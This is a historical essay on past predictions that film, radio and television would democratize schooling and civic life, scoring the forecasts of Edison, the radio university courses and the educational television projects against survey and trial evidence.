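# Past forecasts that new media would democratize education and civic life, and what they imply for forecasts about AI

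## What was predicted, and how such a forecast can be scored

Since the 1910s, inventors, executives, educators and officials have forecast that some new medium would spread learning to everyone and strengthen democracy. They made the forecast for film, then for radio, television, cheap laptops, free online courses and the internet, and many people now make it for artificial intelligence. Similar enthusiasm for classroom tools predates film. In *Futures That Never Happened*, the historians Tyack and Hansot (1985) quote an admirer of the blackboard who in 1841 placed its inventor among the leading contributors to learning, and perhaps among humanity's great benefactors. They also examined fifty years of an index to education journals and found that articles on radio, film, television and programmed instruction tended to rise and fall in waves of four to eight years, each fading as a new cure-all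 appeared.

A wave of articles shows enthusiasm, but not whether a forecast came true. Checking that takes some preparation, because the forecasters promised two different things and often defined their terms loosely.

### Better schools and better citizens

The schooling forecast is that a medium will bring good teaching to everyone. Will Hays, who represented the leading American film producers, told the National Education Association in July 1922 that since the coming of pictures, "the whole world, regardless of age, can go to school." The civic forecast is that a medium will make citizens better informed, more active and harder to mislead. Van Zile (1923) made an extreme version of this forecast in *That Marvel—The Movie*, which quotes Hays's speech and has an introduction by him. Van Zile argued that books reach few people, while film needs no common language and can reach the millions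 who now hold political power. If those millions saw the wars of the past on a screen, they would trust the evidence of their senses over rumour and stop repeating old mistakes. Van Zile wanted a world university of film, built in the United States for several hundred million dollars, and wondered whether the Versailles peace conference would have gone better if the statesmen had spent several hours each morning watching films.

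Van Zile offered examination marks as evidence. These are relevant to the forecast about schooling but hardly to the one about civic life. A pupil can learn geography from a film without becoming any more or less likely to vote as an adult, so the two forecasts need separate evidence.

### Five questions

To democratize a good (schooling, political information, influence) means to extend it to people who lacked it, so that the gap between them and the better-off narrows. The last clause makes this a demanding definition. A medium that lifts everyone by the same amount may do a great deal of good, but it leaves the gap where it was. Five questions separate the ways a forecast can succeed or fail:

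- Access: what share of people could use the medium if they chose to?
- Uptake: what share of those with access use it for the predicted purpose, and keep using it?
- Effect: what change in learning or civic behaviour does the medium cause, compared with what would have happened without it?
- Distribution: how does the effect divide between better-off and worse-off people?
- Control: who decides what the medium carries, and who pays for it?

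The education historian Cuban (1986) argued similarly in *Teachers and Machines* that the impact of classroom technology depends on "accessibility, purpose, and use."

Access is usually the easiest of the five to count, but a high access figure proves little. In a hypothetical district with 1,000 better-off and 1,000 worse-off pupils, a new medium reaches 90% of each group. Pupils who keep using it gain 10 points on a test, and the rest gain nothing.

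| | Better-off pupils | Worse-off pupils |
|---|---|---|
| Access | 90% | 90% |
| Uptake among those with access | 60% | 20% |
| Gain per user | 10 points | 10 points |
| Average gain across the whole group | 5.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Average score before | 70 | 50 |
| Average score after | 75.4 | 51.8 |

The average gain is access times uptake times the gain per user, which is 0.9 × 0.6 × 10 = 5.4 points for the better-off and 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 points for the worse-off. Both groups improve, and the medium works equally well for anyone who uses it, but the gap still widens from 20 points to 23.6. The gap would stay at 20 if uptake among the worse-off also reached 60%, or if each worse-off user gained 30 points, and it would narrow only if one of those figures were higher still.

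Who controls the medium is not a term in the calculation, but it can affect every number in it. An owner who earns more from entertainment than from lessons will tend to supply entertainment, however many homes or schools the medium reaches.

### Measuring an effect

Effect is the hardest of the five to establish, because it depends on a comparison with something that did not happen. One of the tests in Van Zile's book shows the difficulty. Joseph Weber of the University of Kansas tested 485 pupils in a New York school on geography, and they averaged 31.8. Oral lessons raised the average to 45.5. When films followed the lessons, the average was 49.9, and when films came first, it was 52.7. Van Zile presented the last result as a gain of 20.9 points. But oral lessons alone had produced a gain of 13.7, so the films added at most 7.2. They may have added less, since it is unclear from Van Zile's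 account whether the same pupils took every test and improved with practice.

A randomized trial deals with this problem by assigning people or schools to a treatment at random. If the groups are large enough, they start out nearly alike in ability, income and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Any later difference larger than chance would produce must then come from the treatment. Researchers often can't assign treatment at random, for example because a broadcaster has already put up the transmitter. A natural experiment uses an accident of geography or timing instead. If hills block the signal from some villages, for example, researchers can compare them with villages that received it. This works only if the villages don't also differ in other ways that affect the outcome. If the villages behind the hills were also poorer, the comparison mixes the effect of radio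 with the effect of poverty.

Studies also use different tests, and a 7-point gain on one may mean more than a 20-point gain on another. Researchers therefore often express effects in standard deviations (SDs). The SD measures how spread out scores are. When scores follow the usual bell shape, about two-thirds of them lie within one SD of the average. On a test with an SD of 15 points, a gain of 3 points is 0.2 SD, enough to move a pupil from the middle of the class to ahead of about 58% of it. A gain of a full SD would put the same pupil ahead of about 84%.

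Percentages can also be confused with percentage points. If turnout rises from 40% to 44%, it has risen by 4 percentage points, or 10% of its starting level. Around 1921 a trade journal, *Educational Film Magazine*, confused the two in the headline *Film Beat Average Teacher 12.14 Per Cent*. In the test it reported, pupils taught only by film averaged 74.5%, pupils with a superior instructor 66.9% and pupils with an average instructor 61.36%. The film's lead over the average instructor was 13.14 percentage points, or about 21% of the instructor's score. Both gaps the magazine printed are exactly one point too small, which suggests a misprint in the film score. Neither the magazine nor Van Zile, who reports the same test, gives the spread of scores, so the lead can't be converted into SDs.

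### Edison and the textbook

The most quoted of these forecasts came from the inventor Thomas Edison, who also made films and projectors. Muninn's *Thomas Edison's Education Predictions* (2025) traces the several versions of his prediction to their first printing. In July 1913 Edison told Frederick James Smith of the New York Dramatic Mirror that books would "soon be obsolete in the public schools" and that the school system would be completely changed "inside of ten years," which set a deadline of July 1923. In a newspaper reprint of the interview, *Edison Peers Into the Future of the Film*, he also calls film "the great educator of the poorer people." This is a claim about distribution, but he was talking about cheap cinema tickets, not schools.

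The famous version of Edison's forecast appeared in an interview by Hugh Weir in McClure's magazine in November 1922. Edison said film was "destined to revolutionize our educational system" and within a few years would "supplant largely, if not entirely," school textbooks. He put the efficiency of schoolbooks at about two per cent and thought film could reach a hundred. Most people who repeat the quotation take it from Cuban, who took it from a 1939 book on history films by Harry Wise, who took it from Weir. Along the way it lost the part about civic life, where Edison went on to promise "a more alert and more capable generation of citizens and parents."

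The scope of Edison's forecast also changed as people retold it. In a teacher's poem from 1925, which Tyack and Hansot reprint, Edison announces that radio will replace the teacher. Jamison, who had worked with Edison on motion pictures, recalled in *Edison Tried It, Too* (1943) that the forecast concerned textbooks and that he had never seen a direct quotation about replacing teachers.

Edison's dates kept moving. In a January 1919 interview, which Educational Film Magazine's *Edison, Education, and Movies* (1921) reprints, he expected film teaching "without any books whatsoever" and gave no date at all. By the spring of 1922 he was telling Photoplay that the educational picture would come "about ten years from now, maybe," and he listed school boards, teachers and textbook publishers among the obstacles. An editor who welcomed the new moderation, in The Educational Screen's *Ten Years from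 Now*, called the earlier forecast a "pompous absurdity." Then in May 1923, two months before the 1913 deadline, Edison testified in a federal monopoly case against the film company Famous Players. Children would learn from pictures and not from books in twenty years, he said, according to Moving Picture World's *Famous Players Accuses Exhibitor of Violations of His Agreements* (1923). He supported this, as Time's *Education* column noted, with the claim that 85% of knowledge comes through the eye; the columnist replied that people read books with their eyes as well. In 1925 he was back to ten years. (Lapham's Quarterly, which reprints that last forecast as *Missed Opportunity*, dates it to 1921, but Muninn found it in Collier's for February 1925.)

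Edison had a commercial interest in his forecasts, at least at the start. Keeler (2012), in *John Collier, Thomas Edison, and the Educational Promotion of Moving Pictures*, shows that his interviews of the early 1910s also publicized his Home Kinetoscope, a small projector for homes and schools, with films for rent at eight dollars a week. Most of the educators he invited to his laboratory liked what they saw, as an addition to ordinary teaching. The philosopher John Dewey worried that children would watch things being done when they should be doing them. The projector sold poorly. Dino Everett and Marsha Gordon, in Film Atlas' *Edison Home Kinetoscope* (2026), cite an internal report from 1915 that put sales at around 500 of the 4,686 machines manufactured. By then, the company had all but abandoned the system.

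### What schools did

The first detailed national survey of visual equipment in American schools began in January 1936, when the federal Office of Education and the American Council on Education mailed about 21,000 questionnaires, according to The Educational Screen's *Two Signs of Progress*. Tyack and Hansot report that one survey counted about 6,000 silent projectors and 450 sound projectors "in 21,000 districts" that year. The 21,000 appears to be the number of questionnaires sent. *The Use of Visual Equipment in Elementary and Secondary Schools* (1937), by the survey's director, reports replies from about 9,000 school systems. If the totals come from those replies, the average is about 0.7 projectors per system instead of 0.3, which is still very few when one system could run dozens of schools. The replies covered 95% of cities with 5,000 people or more but only a "fair percentage" of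 rural districts, so the count was least complete in rural areas, where projectors were probably scarcest.

Time's *Education* (1937) column reported that 10,000 of 300,000 schoolhouses had a projector for 16 mm film, the small format made for use outside cinemas, and that fewer than 700 of those projectors could play sound. It described a circle in which the shortage of projectors discouraged new films, and the resulting lack of films discouraged new projectors. Entertainment had won control of the medium, as Edison had conceded in 1925, and most Hollywood producers thought the school market was too small to be profitable.

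Access then improved, at least for older pupils. A Commerce Department survey published in 1941 and summarized in *The Audio-Visual Handbook* (1942) found 12,443 projectors for 16 mm film in about 17,500 high schools and colleges. Just over half of the projectors were equipped for sound. Another 9,690 institutions did not reply, and the survey's compilers guessed that only 15 to 20 per cent of those owned a projector. Use lagged behind access. In the 1936 survey, schools used aids that needed no machine more than those that did, and the *Handbook* blamed poor teacher training above all. Film entered schools that decade as one aid among many, which fits Cuban's explanation that teachers adopt a machine when it helps with work they have already decided to do.

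### Scoring the forecast

"Revolutionize" is too vague to score. In 1937 an optimist could have called 10,000 projectors a revolution under way, while a sceptic could have pointed to the 290,000 schoolhouses without one, and the definition of the word would not have shown who was right. The two efficiency figures are hardly better, though they look more precise. Edison told Photoplay that by a hundred per cent he meant a film tested on audiences and remade until everyone understood it, but the McClure's passage gives no test behind the two per cent for books.

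The prediction that films would "supplant largely, if not entirely, the use of textbooks" in "a few years" can be scored because it specifies something to count, an amount and a rough date. Even if "a few years" is read generously as fifteen, the deadline was 1937. A school without a projector could not replace its books with films, and by Time's figures only about one schoolhouse in thirty had one. The share of pupils within reach of a film was higher, because city schools held more pupils than rural ones and the count omits some schools' 35 mm machines, but it was still far too low for films to have largely replaced textbooks. The forecast failed, regardless of how well films taught.

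The 1913 version failed by Edison's own account, since shortly before its deadline he asked for twenty more years. The twenty-year version came due in 1943. Many high schools owned projectors by then, but it failed too, because teachers used films only to supplement their courses. Edison had predicted something close to that in July 1911, when he said that moving pictures would "largely supplement the art of printing" in spreading knowledge. He set no date, and that prediction has held up well, since video is now common in teaching. Writers who collect failed predictions seldom quote it, which is one reason to be careful with their collections.

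## University courses by radio, 1923 to 1941

A radio lecture could reach anyone with a receiver, at home and after work, whereas a film could reach only the schools that owned a projector. The number of receivers in the United States grew from six or seven thousand in 1921 to 10 million in 1928, according to Matt and Fernandez's *Before MOOCs, ‘Colleges of the Air’*. Many educators concluded that a university could now teach the whole country.

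In the early years of broadcasting, Michael Pupin, a physicist and inventor at Columbia University, predicted in *Popular Science* that a famous professor's radio lecture would reach perhaps 100,000 people, according to *The MORU as Precursor to the MOOC* (2013). Each would pay ten cents to listen and then take a written examination, so a lecture would bring in $10,000.

Massachusetts officials, who already had radio students, made a similar forecast. The state had no state university, so its education department ran adult courses through a Division of University Extension. In its bulletin, the division celebrated a "University of the Air, whose campus is the ether of the earth," and predicted that the American radio audience would soon double from thirty million. *Radio Extension Courses Broadcast for Credit* (Atkinson, 1941) reprints the passage from a January 1936 bulletin, but much of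 the text probably dates from about 1927, because it mentions "the four years since September, 1923."

Oglethorpe University, a small private institution near Atlanta, made the boldest promise. On 5 June 1931 it began a "complete program of college education by lectures over the radio," offering 23 courses with fifty-minute lectures, as on campus. But a student could earn only a quarter of a degree by radio. Oglethorpe's leaders expected the station to make money.

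The magazine Radio Broadcast (1925) reported that many people thought radio could never provide the personal contact needed for teaching, while others were content with what it could do.

### Atkinson's census

Carroll Atkinson, who wrote several books on educational radio, tried to find every American course that a college or state agency had broadcast for academic credit. He found thirteen institutions that had done so since 1923. Twelve had broadcast a total of 140 courses, and the thirteenth, Oglethorpe, could not tell him how many it had given. The recorded enrolments came to 9,399. Eight institutions had records of who earned credit, 1,614 students in all, and Atkinson's "conservatively rough estimate" was that about 20% of enrolled students nationwide earned credit. Only one credit course was offered in 1940–41, and nobody enrolled in it.

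The 20% figure is misleading because one institution dominates it. Massachusetts accounts for 7,952 of the 9,399 enrolments but only 632 of the credits. Everywhere else, there were 1,447 enrolments and 982 credits, a completion rate of 68%. The true rate may have been higher, because some of those enrolments come from institutions with no record of credits. Most students outside Massachusetts finished, but there were few of them, about 21 per course.

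| | Courses | Enrolments | Earned credit | Share of enrolments | Credits per course |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts (station WBZ), 1923–34 | 46 | 7,734 | 617 | 8% | 13 |
| Iowa, 1925–27 | 35 | 372 | 272 | 73% | 8 |
| Hawaii, 1935–40 | 3 | 156 | 142 | 91% | 47 |
| Akron, 1939 | 1 | 15 | 5 | 33% | 5 |

In Massachusetts anyone could listen to the courses for free. A listener who wanted to study seriously mailed a name, an address and one dollar, received printed material for the eight lessons, and sent written exercises to the lecturer. The first course, on household management, drew three students. A year later 632 people signed up for a course on contemporary American literature, and 64 of them earned credit. Barbers, baseball players, nuns in Wisconsin and a rancher in Alberta enrolled in the early courses.

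Enrolling cost so little that the 8% is hard to interpret. Someone who followed every lecture but skipped the exercises counts as a non-completer, and Atkinson thought credit was only a minor part of what the service offered. Completion rates for free online courses were later hard to interpret for the same reason. Still, anyone who forecasts a university of the air is promising more than interesting talks, and by that standard 617 credits in eleven years is a small number.

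Interest also declined. In Atkinson's table, the 24 courses that had begun by October 1927 drew 5,358 enrolments, an average of 223. The other 22 averaged 108, and twelve of them drew none. After 1930, only one course reached 100 enrolments. The 1936 bulletin still contained the phrase "every indication of an increasing interest," presumably because the old text had not been revised.

Iowa ran its courses much more like ordinary correspondence study. A student paid $10 for the first course, listened to twelve 20-minute lectures, submitted written work and took a supervised examination. TIME reported in 1925 that a course costing $200 to $600 on campus cost about $60 by radio. At Iowa's prices, $60 bought about seven courses, so TIME's figures seem to be for a semester of study rather than a single course. Iowa's completion rate was nine times that of Massachusetts, but each course produced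 fewer credits because Iowa's courses attracted fewer than eleven students on average.

One of those students was Clifford Lideen, who had finished about three and a half years of a degree before the First World War left him bedridden. Radio courses allowed him to graduate in June 1925. No one could have earned an entire degree by radio, because Iowa broadcast too few courses and its rules forbade it. The university gave up the format after 1927. Its correspondence staff recalled that the novelty had worn off, that stronger stations nearby drowned out the signal, and that instructors resented the extra work for little pay.

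Hawaii's courses came closest to democratizing education in the strict sense. They were mainly for teachers on the smaller islands who could not attend classes in Honolulu, and three-quarters of the students in the first course lived on those islands. Students wrote a paper every week and could form listening groups with colleagues. The university held examinations on each island, and for the second course the station donated the airtime and promised not to reschedule the broadcasts. Of 156 enrolments, 142 ended in credit. Atkinson counted the two semesters of a music course separately, so some people appear twice. Many of the students were working towards a degree, which gave them an unusually strong reason to finish.

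In 1939 the University of Akron mailed about 500 announcements of a poetry course on a busy local station, and fifteen people signed up. Harlan Hamilton, who taught the course, reckoned that its sixteen fifteen-minute broadcasts equaled two weeks of campus lectures. The rest of the course was reading. Hamilton also thought that lectures scholarly enough for a college course would bore most listeners, that lectures pitched at most listeners would be of little help to serious students, and that better teaching might not resolve this conflict.

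### Missing records and dull professors

Atkinson's figures are the best available, but they are poor. Nebraska did not count students who listened separately from those who only did the correspondence work. Oglethorpe's president told Atkinson that the number of credited students "would run up into the hundreds," but three years of letters and telegrams produced no records, and Atkinson doubted the claim. The station broadcast at only 100 watts, and the $15 fee was a lot for Georgia teachers, many of whom earned about $80 a month. An earlier survey, by S. E. Frost in 1937, described a Colorado course for rural teachers that never aired. The college had announced it for 1930 but dropped it because few rural schools had receivers.

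No one measured the effect of the broadcasts. Students who earned credit had usually read the textbooks, written the assignments and sat the examination, and might have done just as well without a radio. California's extension officials thought that the 36 full credits from 65 students in their 1927 course were above average for correspondence work. The lectures may have helped these students persist, but the students had chosen the radio version themselves. Iowa's staff said they couldn't tell whether correspondence students who listened did better than those who didn't.

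Atkinson mainly blamed the professors. He believed in radio, admired quiz shows and news commentators as educators of the masses, and complained that so many college teachers were "dry and uninteresting." He also blamed students for caring more about degrees than learning. Many lectures may have been dull, but his own census gives little support for dullness as the main problem. Nearly everyone who took Hawaii's courses stayed to the end, and Nebraska's courses stopped for a reason unrelated to the lecturing.

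### How educators lost their airtime

Giving away an hour of airtime cost a station almost nothing in 1924, but ten years later that hour was worth real money, and university courses lost their slots. The University of Nebraska broadcast its first radio course in 1924 from its own transmitter. In 1925 it moved its programmes to a stronger commercial station, KFAB, then owned by a car dealership. This worked while the station had hours to fill. In January 1932 KFAB joined the Columbia Broadcasting System (CBS), and network programmes began to push lectures to later hours or off the schedule. The station cancelled one course after students had enrolled, to make room for a sponsored programme. The last course ended in May 1933. In Massachusetts, WBZ stopped giving the extension division regular afternoon and evening hours after 1934.

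Universities with their own stations depended on the Federal Radio Commission, which Congress created in 1927 to sort out interference and which decided who could broadcast, on which frequency and at what hours. Current's *Tuning out education, Chapter 3*, from a history by Eugene Leach, quotes the programme director of the University of Arkansas station, who complained in 1932 that the commission never closed an educational station: "It merely cuts off our head, our arms and our legs." The commission had given his station such poor hours that the station leased all but half an hour a day to advertisers. According to *The Rise & Fall of Broadcast Reform*, a review of the historian Robert McChesney's work, the number of nonprofit stations of all kinds, including religious and labour stations, fell from over 200 in 1927 to 65 in 1934. Leach attributes the losses among school-run stations partly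 to the commission and commercial competition, and partly to the educators' lack of money and resourcefulness.

Educators were split, and one camp favoured "cooperation," which meant giving up on separate stations and accepting free time from commercial ones. In 1930 the Carnegie Corporation, a large foundation, and the network NBC helped set up the National Advisory Council on Radio in Education to promote this policy. The council wasn't simply a front for NBC, since the university presidents who led it had shrinking budgets, and free network time looked like the cheapest way to reach people. But Current reports that NBC had a right to approve the council's director, and that one of the council's vice-presidents, Robert Hutchins of the University of Chicago, also held a paid place on NBC's own advisory council.

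The other camp wanted its own channels, and in December 1930 nine educational organizations formed the rival National Committee on Education by Radio. Its chairman, Joy Morgan, had a bill drafted to reserve 15% of the country's radio channels for educators and government agencies, and Senator Simeon Fess of Ohio introduced it early in 1931. Morgan told a national assembly that year that "New Yorkism" was a greater danger to Americans than communism. The committee's spokesmen hoped radio would restore informed citizenship as well as teach, but they were much vaguer about what the stations should carry.

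The decisive vote came in 1934, when Congress was rewriting communications law. NAB (1934), the newsletter of the commercial broadcasters' association, printed the text of a proposal to reserve one-fourth of all radio facilities for educational, religious, labour and similar nonprofit groups. The reserved facilities and those of commercial stations were to be "equally desirable", a clause clearly meant to prevent nonprofit groups from being given only leftover hours, as college stations had been. According to the trade magazine Broadcasting (1935), the Paulist Fathers, a Catholic order, lobbied for reserved channels alongside educators and some unions.

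Lawmakers rejected the 25% share, and the resulting Communications Act did not provide for a public broadcasting service, as First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Communications Act of 1934* notes. Section 307(c) required the new Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to study fixed shares and report by 1 February 1935. The FCC (1934) opened hearings in October 1934. It then advised Congress against fixed shares, which left educators dependent on cooperation.

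Cooperation soon disappointed its own supporters. In 1930 a CBS vice-president had promised that the companies would gladly hand over facilities once educators learned to hold an audience. Thomas Reed, a political scientist, tried cooperation as chairman of a committee that ran a long civic series on NBC, *You and Your Government*. His committee's report, parts of which the National Committee on Education by Radio (1937) reprinted, concluded that educational broadcasting had become "the poor relation of commercial broadcasting." NBC couldn't tell the committee which stations would carry the programmes, so teachers couldn't plan around them, and the report described classes losing a series midway "because the time is sold." According to Rethinking Schools, within months of the 1934 Act the industry began to distance itself from the Advisory Council and urged Carnegie to stop funding it. Carnegie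 did so in 1937.

Leach (1983) argues in *Tuning Out Education* that the promise of cooperation was a powerful cause of the educators' defeats because it made reserved channels look unnecessary. This explains persuasively how they lost the airwaves, but it explains less well why the credit courses failed. Enrolment in Massachusetts collapsed while WBZ was still giving the division good hours, and Iowa dropped its courses even though it owned its station. Henry Link, a psychologist who studied markets, wrote in the reformers' own newsletter, *Education by Radio*, that a powerful station and a favourable hour do not bring an audience by themselves. Many people who had a radio and a free evening preferred to listen to a dance orchestra. The newspaper writer Siegel (1937) counted a bored student's ability to "just swing the dial" among the attractions of school by radio.

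### School broadcasts that lasted

Broadcasts to classrooms did better, partly because pupils could not change the station. These "schools of the air" broadcast short programmes for pupils, and the teacher prepared the class and led the work afterwards. Benjamin Darrow, a former teacher who helped found the Ohio School of the Air in 1929, called his book on the subject *Radio: The Assistant Teacher*. Smith (2023), in *Textbooks of the Air*, cites an estimate by the education writer William Bianchi that 2.5 million American pupils listened to such programmes at their peak.

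The Ohio project ended within a decade, when the state legislature cut its budget. The Wisconsin School of the Air lasted almost half a century. By the late 1940s, Bianchi found, its programmes attracted nearly a third of the state's pupils from kindergarten to eighth grade. Smith credits the practice of having teachers register their classes for each series, which let the organizers show legislators how many children they were serving. The university also owned the station, WHA, and no sponsor could buy the slot.

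WHA, the Wisconsin station that broadcast to schools, also taught adults. Its College of the Air began in 1933 with agriculture and later taught home economics and even typing, according to On Wisconsin's *MOOC, Meet MORC*. The university never gave formal credit for these courses. For a time it recognized listeners who passed an examination, but the station's public relations director told Atkinson that the practice had largely lapsed for lack of interest. So the adults wanted the programmes more than the certificates. The school broadcasts, by contrast, had a teacher in the room to make pupils work on what they heard.

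Reaching a third of the state's pupils was impressive, but it doesn't show how much they learned. Cuban judged that radio had fallen well short of its promise nationally, since by 1945 receivers were far less common in classrooms than blackboards.

### Lessons that made pupils answer

Much stronger evidence of learning came from Nicaragua in the 1970s, where a Stanford University team worked with local educators on radio lessons in primary-school mathematics, paid for by the US Agency for International Development. The method, now called interactive radio instruction, requires pupils to do something every few moments, unlike a lecture. A voice on the radio asks the class to add two numbers aloud, count a handful of seeds or write an answer, then pauses for a few seconds so that most children can respond before it gives the right answer. The teacher keeps order, helps those who are stuck and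 continues with exercises after the broadcast. The team tested its lessons in classrooms and revised them when too many pupils answered incorrectly.

In 1981 the economist Dean Jamison and colleagues reported a randomized trial of these lessons in the Journal of Educational Psychology. Of the 88 first-grade classes in the trial, some received the radio lessons, some received printed workbooks, and the rest carried on as usual. After a year, the workbooks had raised mathematics scores by about a third of a standard deviation, and the radio lessons by more than a full standard deviation. The gap between rural and urban pupils also narrowed. Narrowing such gaps is part of the definition of democratizing, and no one running the American credit courses ever tried to show that their courses did this.

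Few educational programmes of any kind produce gains that large, and later radio projects mostly did not match them. Jennifer Ho and Hetal Thukral reviewed the later evidence for Education Development Center in 2009 and found that pupils taught this way usually outscored comparison pupils, by margins that varied widely between countries and subjects. Their employer produces such programmes, and many of the later studies did not assign classes randomly, so the average gain is less certain than the result in Nicaragua. The Nicaraguan broadcasts stopped around the time of the 1979 revolution, but education ministries and aid agencies adapted the method in other countries, often for schools with few trained teachers.

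## Teaching by television: classroom projects, Sesame Street and Telesecundaria

Radio could not show a diagram, and early enthusiasts expected television to solve that problem. In 1933 the University of Iowa announced the first regular series of educational programmes with sound and pictures from an American university. The few people with televisions, probably mostly amateurs who had built their own, also had to switch on a radio to hear the lecture. In 1935 the magazine Short Wave Craft predicted that television would bring lectures "of every conceivable kind" into the home and said it was "possibly a year or two off," according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Predictions for Educational TV in the 1930s*. Most American homes did not have a television until well after the Second World War.

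By the 1950s forecasters were thinking mainly about schools. The baby boom had filled classrooms, and there weren't enough trained teachers. Weber (2023), in *Decentring the Broadcasting Dispositif*, reports that enthusiasts promised television would improve teaching, because the best teacher in a field could reach a vast number of pupils, and cut costs, because one teacher could do the work of many. William Benton, a publisher and former senator, had seen an ordinary Miami schoolteacher hold the attention of three hundred children by television. In *Oral essays on education*, he recommended the technique as a way "to relieve this teacher shortage" and congratulated the Ford Foundation on its leadership.

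Campaigners for non-commercial stations also promised that television would help rural, black and other poorly served pupils. In 1952 the FCC reserved 242 television channels for non-commercial use, something radio educators had failed to win in 1934. But the people who controlled the new stations did not always share the campaigners' aim. Weber cites the historian Allison Perlman, who found that some southern states put television into black schools to help preserve segregation after the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1954. Officials could argue that these schools now had the most modern equipment and did not need to be integrated.

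Most of the money came from the Ford Foundation. Genshaw (1990), in *A History of the Midwest Program on Airborne Television Instruction, 1959-1971*, puts the foundation's investment in educational television at about $70 million between 1955 and 1965. Teachers had little say in how it was spent. Cuban wrote that television "was hurled at teachers" by people who did not teach.

### Hagerstown

Washington County, Maryland, whose main town is Hagerstown, ran the largest trial of teaching by cable. The county proposed to teach basic subjects by television in every grade and test whether this would relieve the teacher shortage and save money. Lessons began in September 1956. According to the school system's *Washington County Closed Circuit Television Report* (1963), the network reached 6,000 pupils in its first year and 20,500 by 1963, when it connected every public school in the county. Five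 studios sent out more than 125 lessons a week, most of them live.

Pupils still spent most of the day with an ordinary teacher. Elementary pupils watched television for 7% to 13% of their class time, and high-school pupils seldom watched for more than 10%. Junior-high pupils watched for almost a third of their class time, which the staff thought might be too much.

Manufacturers donated $300,000 worth of equipment, and the Ford Foundation and its education fund paid about $200,000 a year for five years. (Former staff, in the timeline *50 Years of Instructional Television in Washington County, Maryland*, put Ford's contribution at $2 million.) One engineer had guessed that renting the cable would cost $2.5 million a year, but the telephone company designed a simpler system for about $150,000. The county hoped to save money through larger classes, and Weber reports that some televised classes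 were up to four times the usual size of 32. But about seventy people now spent most of their time working on television.

The county reported that pupils did at least as well with television as without it in every subject, and that elementary pupils learned arithmetic much faster. But it called the project "not a formal research experiment." The county was also rewriting its curriculum and organizing its teachers into teams during the same years, and either change could have raised arithmetic scores on its own.

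The superintendent, William Brish, claimed less than the forecasters had. In *A Message From Superintendent Brish* (1963) he described television as a "valuable addition" to the school programme rather than a substitute for teachers. He said the county was covering the cost with savings from redeploying staff, equipment and buildings, so by his account television roughly paid for itself but had not made schooling cheaper.

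Costs did not fall with time, either. Klees and Wells (1976), in *A Cost Analysis of Instructional Television in Hagerstown*, calculated an average cost of $50 per pupil, or 44 cents per hour each pupil watched. Production was becoming more expensive while schools used television for fewer hours.

Taxpayers began complaining about the expense around the time the county took over the full bill from Ford. In 1977 the county gave up the cable network, saving $240,000 a year, and began sending schools videocassettes, which teachers could stop and replay. As the tape library grew, the county needed fewer new lessons and fewer people to make them, and it cut the last television post in 2000. The former staff blame taxpayers and officials for abandoning a success. They may be partly right, but the cassettes also did much of the same job for less money.

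### Lessons from an aeroplane

Cable was practical for a single county. To reach a whole region, the Ford Foundation and the manufacturer Westinghouse put a transmitter in an aeroplane. A Westinghouse engineer, Charles Nobles, had worked out in 1944 that a signal from 25,000 feet could travel 225 miles in every direction. In 1961 the Midwest Program on Airborne Television Instruction (MPATI) began regular broadcasts of taped lessons to schools in parts of six states from a plane flying figures of eight over Indiana.

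The planners estimated that a six-channel service would cost $1 or $2 per pupil each year, less than a textbook, assuming an audience of nine million pupils. A plane costs the same to fly however many schools watch, so the cost per pupil depended almost entirely on how many joined.

Too few schools joined MPATI for it to support itself. Genshaw reports that it had 1,608 member schools in January 1966, and that teachers were using its programmes with 443,428 pupils. The proposed budget for that school year was about $1.85 million, or $4.17 for each of those pupils, and the service had two channels instead of six. MPATI wanted 5,600 member schools to cover its costs. It raised the annual fee from $1 per pupil to $2 and then to $2.50, after which 426 schools left and its income fell.

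Schools could also watch without paying, because anyone with the right receiver could pick up the signal. In 1963 more than a third of the equipped schools in the region were not members. The plane served two time zones and many school timetables, so lessons often came at the wrong hour.

MPATI had only an experimental licence, so it asked the FCC for six permanent channels. While the FCC took two and a half years to decide, schools hesitated to join a service that might soon close. Other educational broadcasters opposed the request. In July 1965 the FCC refused it and suggested a different band, for which MPATI would have needed new equipment. MPATI, to which Ford had committed $15.2 million, ended its broadcasts in May 1968 and dissolved in 1971.

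Nobody knows how much the pupils learned. MPATI planned to compare more than 40,000 pupils who watched with others who did not, but Ford's first grant included nothing for evaluation, and money for the work soon ran short. Only anecdotes are left. In a film made partly to recruit new members, a principal in Dublin, Ohio, said that the share of pupils who named science as their favourite subject had risen from 4% to 46%. Tracey and Stefaniak, who describe the film in *MPATI* (2014), also interviewed a man who had watched the lessons in Indianapolis when he was eleven. He remembered a teacher droning in front of a blackboard. His class watched two or three times and then stopped.

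### American Samoa

The most ambitious project was in American Samoa, a US territory in the South Pacific with little more than 20,000 people. Officials wanted pupils to learn in English, but many teachers had little training and limited English. Governor H. Rex Lee decided to rebuild the schools around television. Teachers from the mainland taught the core subjects from a central studio, and Samoan teachers then led practice in the classroom. Within a few years, most pupils spent a quarter to a third of their class time on televised lessons.

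Broadcasts began on 4 October 1964. Wilbur Schramm, a communications scholar who later co-wrote a history of the project, called it the first "all-out attempt to modernize an educational system" through television in a developing region, as Hack Education (2015) reports. President Lyndon Johnson visited a school there and said that "Samoan children are learning twice as fast as they once did."

That claim is hard to check because Lee's government introduced television together with new schools and a new curriculum, across the territory and within a few years. That left no similar group of Samoan pupils for comparison. Johnson's enthusiasm still influenced policy elsewhere. On a trip to El Salvador, he announced a $1.9 million loan and a $700,000 gift for instructional television, and said that Samoa had inspired him.

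In Samoa, older pupils and their teachers were the first to tire of the lessons. During the 1970s classroom teachers regained control of what they taught and when, and by the end of the decade television only supplemented their teaching. R. M. Thomas, who visited the islands periodically between 1968 and 1977 and returned for more interviews in 1979, published his account as *The rise and decline of an educational technology* (1980). The territory was also small, so it had few pupils over whom to spread the cost of its studios and transmitters.

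### Equal results, little use

Pupils could learn from a screen. In 1967 Godwin Chu and Wilbur Schramm reviewed 207 studies containing 421 comparisons between televised and ordinary teaching. In 308 of the comparisons the difference was too small to rule out chance. Television did better in 63 and ordinary teaching in 50. Many of the studies were small and could easily have missed a real difference. But if either method had been much better, the other 113 results would probably have been more lopsided. Jamison, Suppes and Wells (1974), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Instructional Media*, also found few significant differences between media.

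Yet schools made little use of television. In 1967, the Carnegie Commission on Educational Television concluded that if television disappeared from schools, American education would be "fundamentally unchanged." Genshaw cites surveys from three states between 1970 and 1981 in which teachers reported using television for 2% to 4% of their weekly teaching time. Cuban found that most teachers seldom used it.

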